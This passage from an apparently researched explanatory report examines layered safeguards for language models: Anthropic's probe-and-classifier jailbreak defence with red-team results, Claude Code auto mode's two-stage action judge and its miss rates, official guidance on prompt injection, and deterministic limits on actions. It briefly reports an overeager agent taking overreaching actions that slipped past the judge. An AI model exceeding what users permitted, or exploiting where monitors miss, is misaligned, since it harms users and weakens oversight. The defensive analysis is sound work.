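3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply together.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

In a month-long live trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were flagged, so it may include some correct detections.

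The savings follow from simple arithmetic. If the cheap stage costs *c*₁ per query, the expensive stage costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of queries reaches the expensive stage, the average cost is:

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

An earlier version of the system used a small language model instead of the probe. That model needed about a third as much compute as the second classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the system used an average of 0.33 + 0.10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. The probe needs almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. This matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to compute if it runs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

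Anthropic tested resistance by having people try to get answers to eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table compares four versions of the system.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
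| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better resistance. At the rate in the top row, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different chatbots, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. Results also depend on who does the testing. No one in the reward programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions past the system in the third row, but experts outside the programme did.

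The size of the reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The version with the probe also refuses more queries than the two versions above it in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the two stages make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, the probe's and the Haiku classifier's rankings agreed less than those of two text-based classifiers, and combining the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers used the same exchanges to choose the weights for combining the scores, which slightly favours the combination, but equal weights worked nearly as well. The two stages may make different errors because the probe reads the chatbot's internal activity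 while the classifier reads its text. Giving judges different inputs may therefore be as useful as using different models.

### When a second stage adds misses

A second stage, like human review, cannot catch an attack that never reaches it. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that sends a message to the next stage only if its score falls within a set margin of the threshold. A wider margin sends more messages on, so the pipeline is more expensive to run but misses fewer attacks.

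Claude Code's auto mode has a fast filter that answers "yes" or "no" in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it answers "yes", the same model looks at the action again and reasons before deciding. Only an action that both stages flag is blocked. With *m* for miss rates and *f* for false-positive rates, the totals are:

$$m_{\text{total}} = m_{\text{filter}} + (1-m_{\text{filter}})\,m_{\text{reasoning}}, \qquad f_{\text{total}} = f_{\text{filter}} \times f_{\text{reasoning}}$$

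Here the reasoning stage's rates cover only the actions the filter flagged, so misses add up across the stages while false alarms fall. Anthropic's results show both effects.

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

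The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also cleared about 11% of the overreaching actions the filter had correctly flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample, and the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. Most importantly, the overreaching actions came from an overeager agent rather than an attacker. The synthetic attempts, many of them disguised, are closer to an attack, but Anthropic gives no miss rate for prompt injections.

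Even a 0.4% false-positive rate gives a 55% chance of at least one false alarm over a long task with 200 verdicts, assuming independent errors. Auto mode therefore lets the agent try another approach after a refusal. To prevent endless attempts, it stops the agent and consults the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

People are not necessarily a better check than the classifier. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. According to the developer blog Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 937. These figures are second-hand, and they do not measure how well either handles text written to mislead the classifier.

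### Official guidance on filtering

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not treat filtering as a complete defence. When it announced an earlier edition of its classification of attacks on AI systems, it warned that developers had no foolproof defence. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists three kinds of attack on generative AI, according to Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025): supply-chain attacks, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. A judge that reads users' messages is exposed to direct prompting, and one that reads emails or web pages is exposed to indirect injection. A supply-chain attack could compromise the judge itself if the developer downloads it from someone else.

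Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that NIST is concerned about the lack of reliable benchmarks for defences. NIST wants developers to test new defences against attacks they did not foresee, but such tests are slow and difficult, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. It writes in its guidance, quoted in *OWASP LLM01:2025*, that it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". SC Media, in an article produced with OWASP, recommends strict boundaries and layered safeguards to reduce the risk.

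Developers have made similar statements about their own products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) warned that defences "cannot rely only on filtering inputs". It reports that classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed attacks, which resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. Detecting these attacks can be as hard as detecting a lie, and the classifier often lacks the necessary context. OpenAI gives no detection rates, so its warning rests on the company's experience.

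### Limits on what an approved input can cause

The NCSC recommends putting more effort into deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what a system can do whatever the model outputs. It is wary of code that searches for known hostile phrases, because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Limits on actions are harder to evade. If ABC Company's chatbot can read the staff handbook but has no connection to the payroll system, no message can make it change someone's salary.

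Auto mode also uses fixed rules around its judge. The judge does not review actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can check later. Auto mode suspends any standing user rule that it recognises as letting the agent run any command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the judge. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of these rules is incomplete, so even a deterministic check protects only against the cases its author included.

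David C also endorses the principle that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that reads email from strangers should therefore have access only to tools that the company would let a stranger use. This can make the assistant less useful, since it could no longer read a supplier's invoice and pay it in the same step.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so a separate system limits how much the worker can pay out. Suppose a refund agent has a limit of $500 per refund and receives 100 fraudulent requests. If its judge misses 10 of them, the company loses at most $5,000. Lowering the limit to $50 would reduce the maximum loss to $500, as would cutting the judge's miss rate from 10% to 1%. The lower limit would still apply if an attacker found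 a way to mislead the judge more often, but if the attacker had unlimited attempts, the company would also need a cap on total refunds.

ChatGPT has a check designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the assistant try another way. This can stop a data leak even if the hostile text passed every earlier filter. Some actions cannot be limited this way without defeating the purpose of the system. If the remaining risk is too high, the NCSC advises that the system may not be a good use for a language model.
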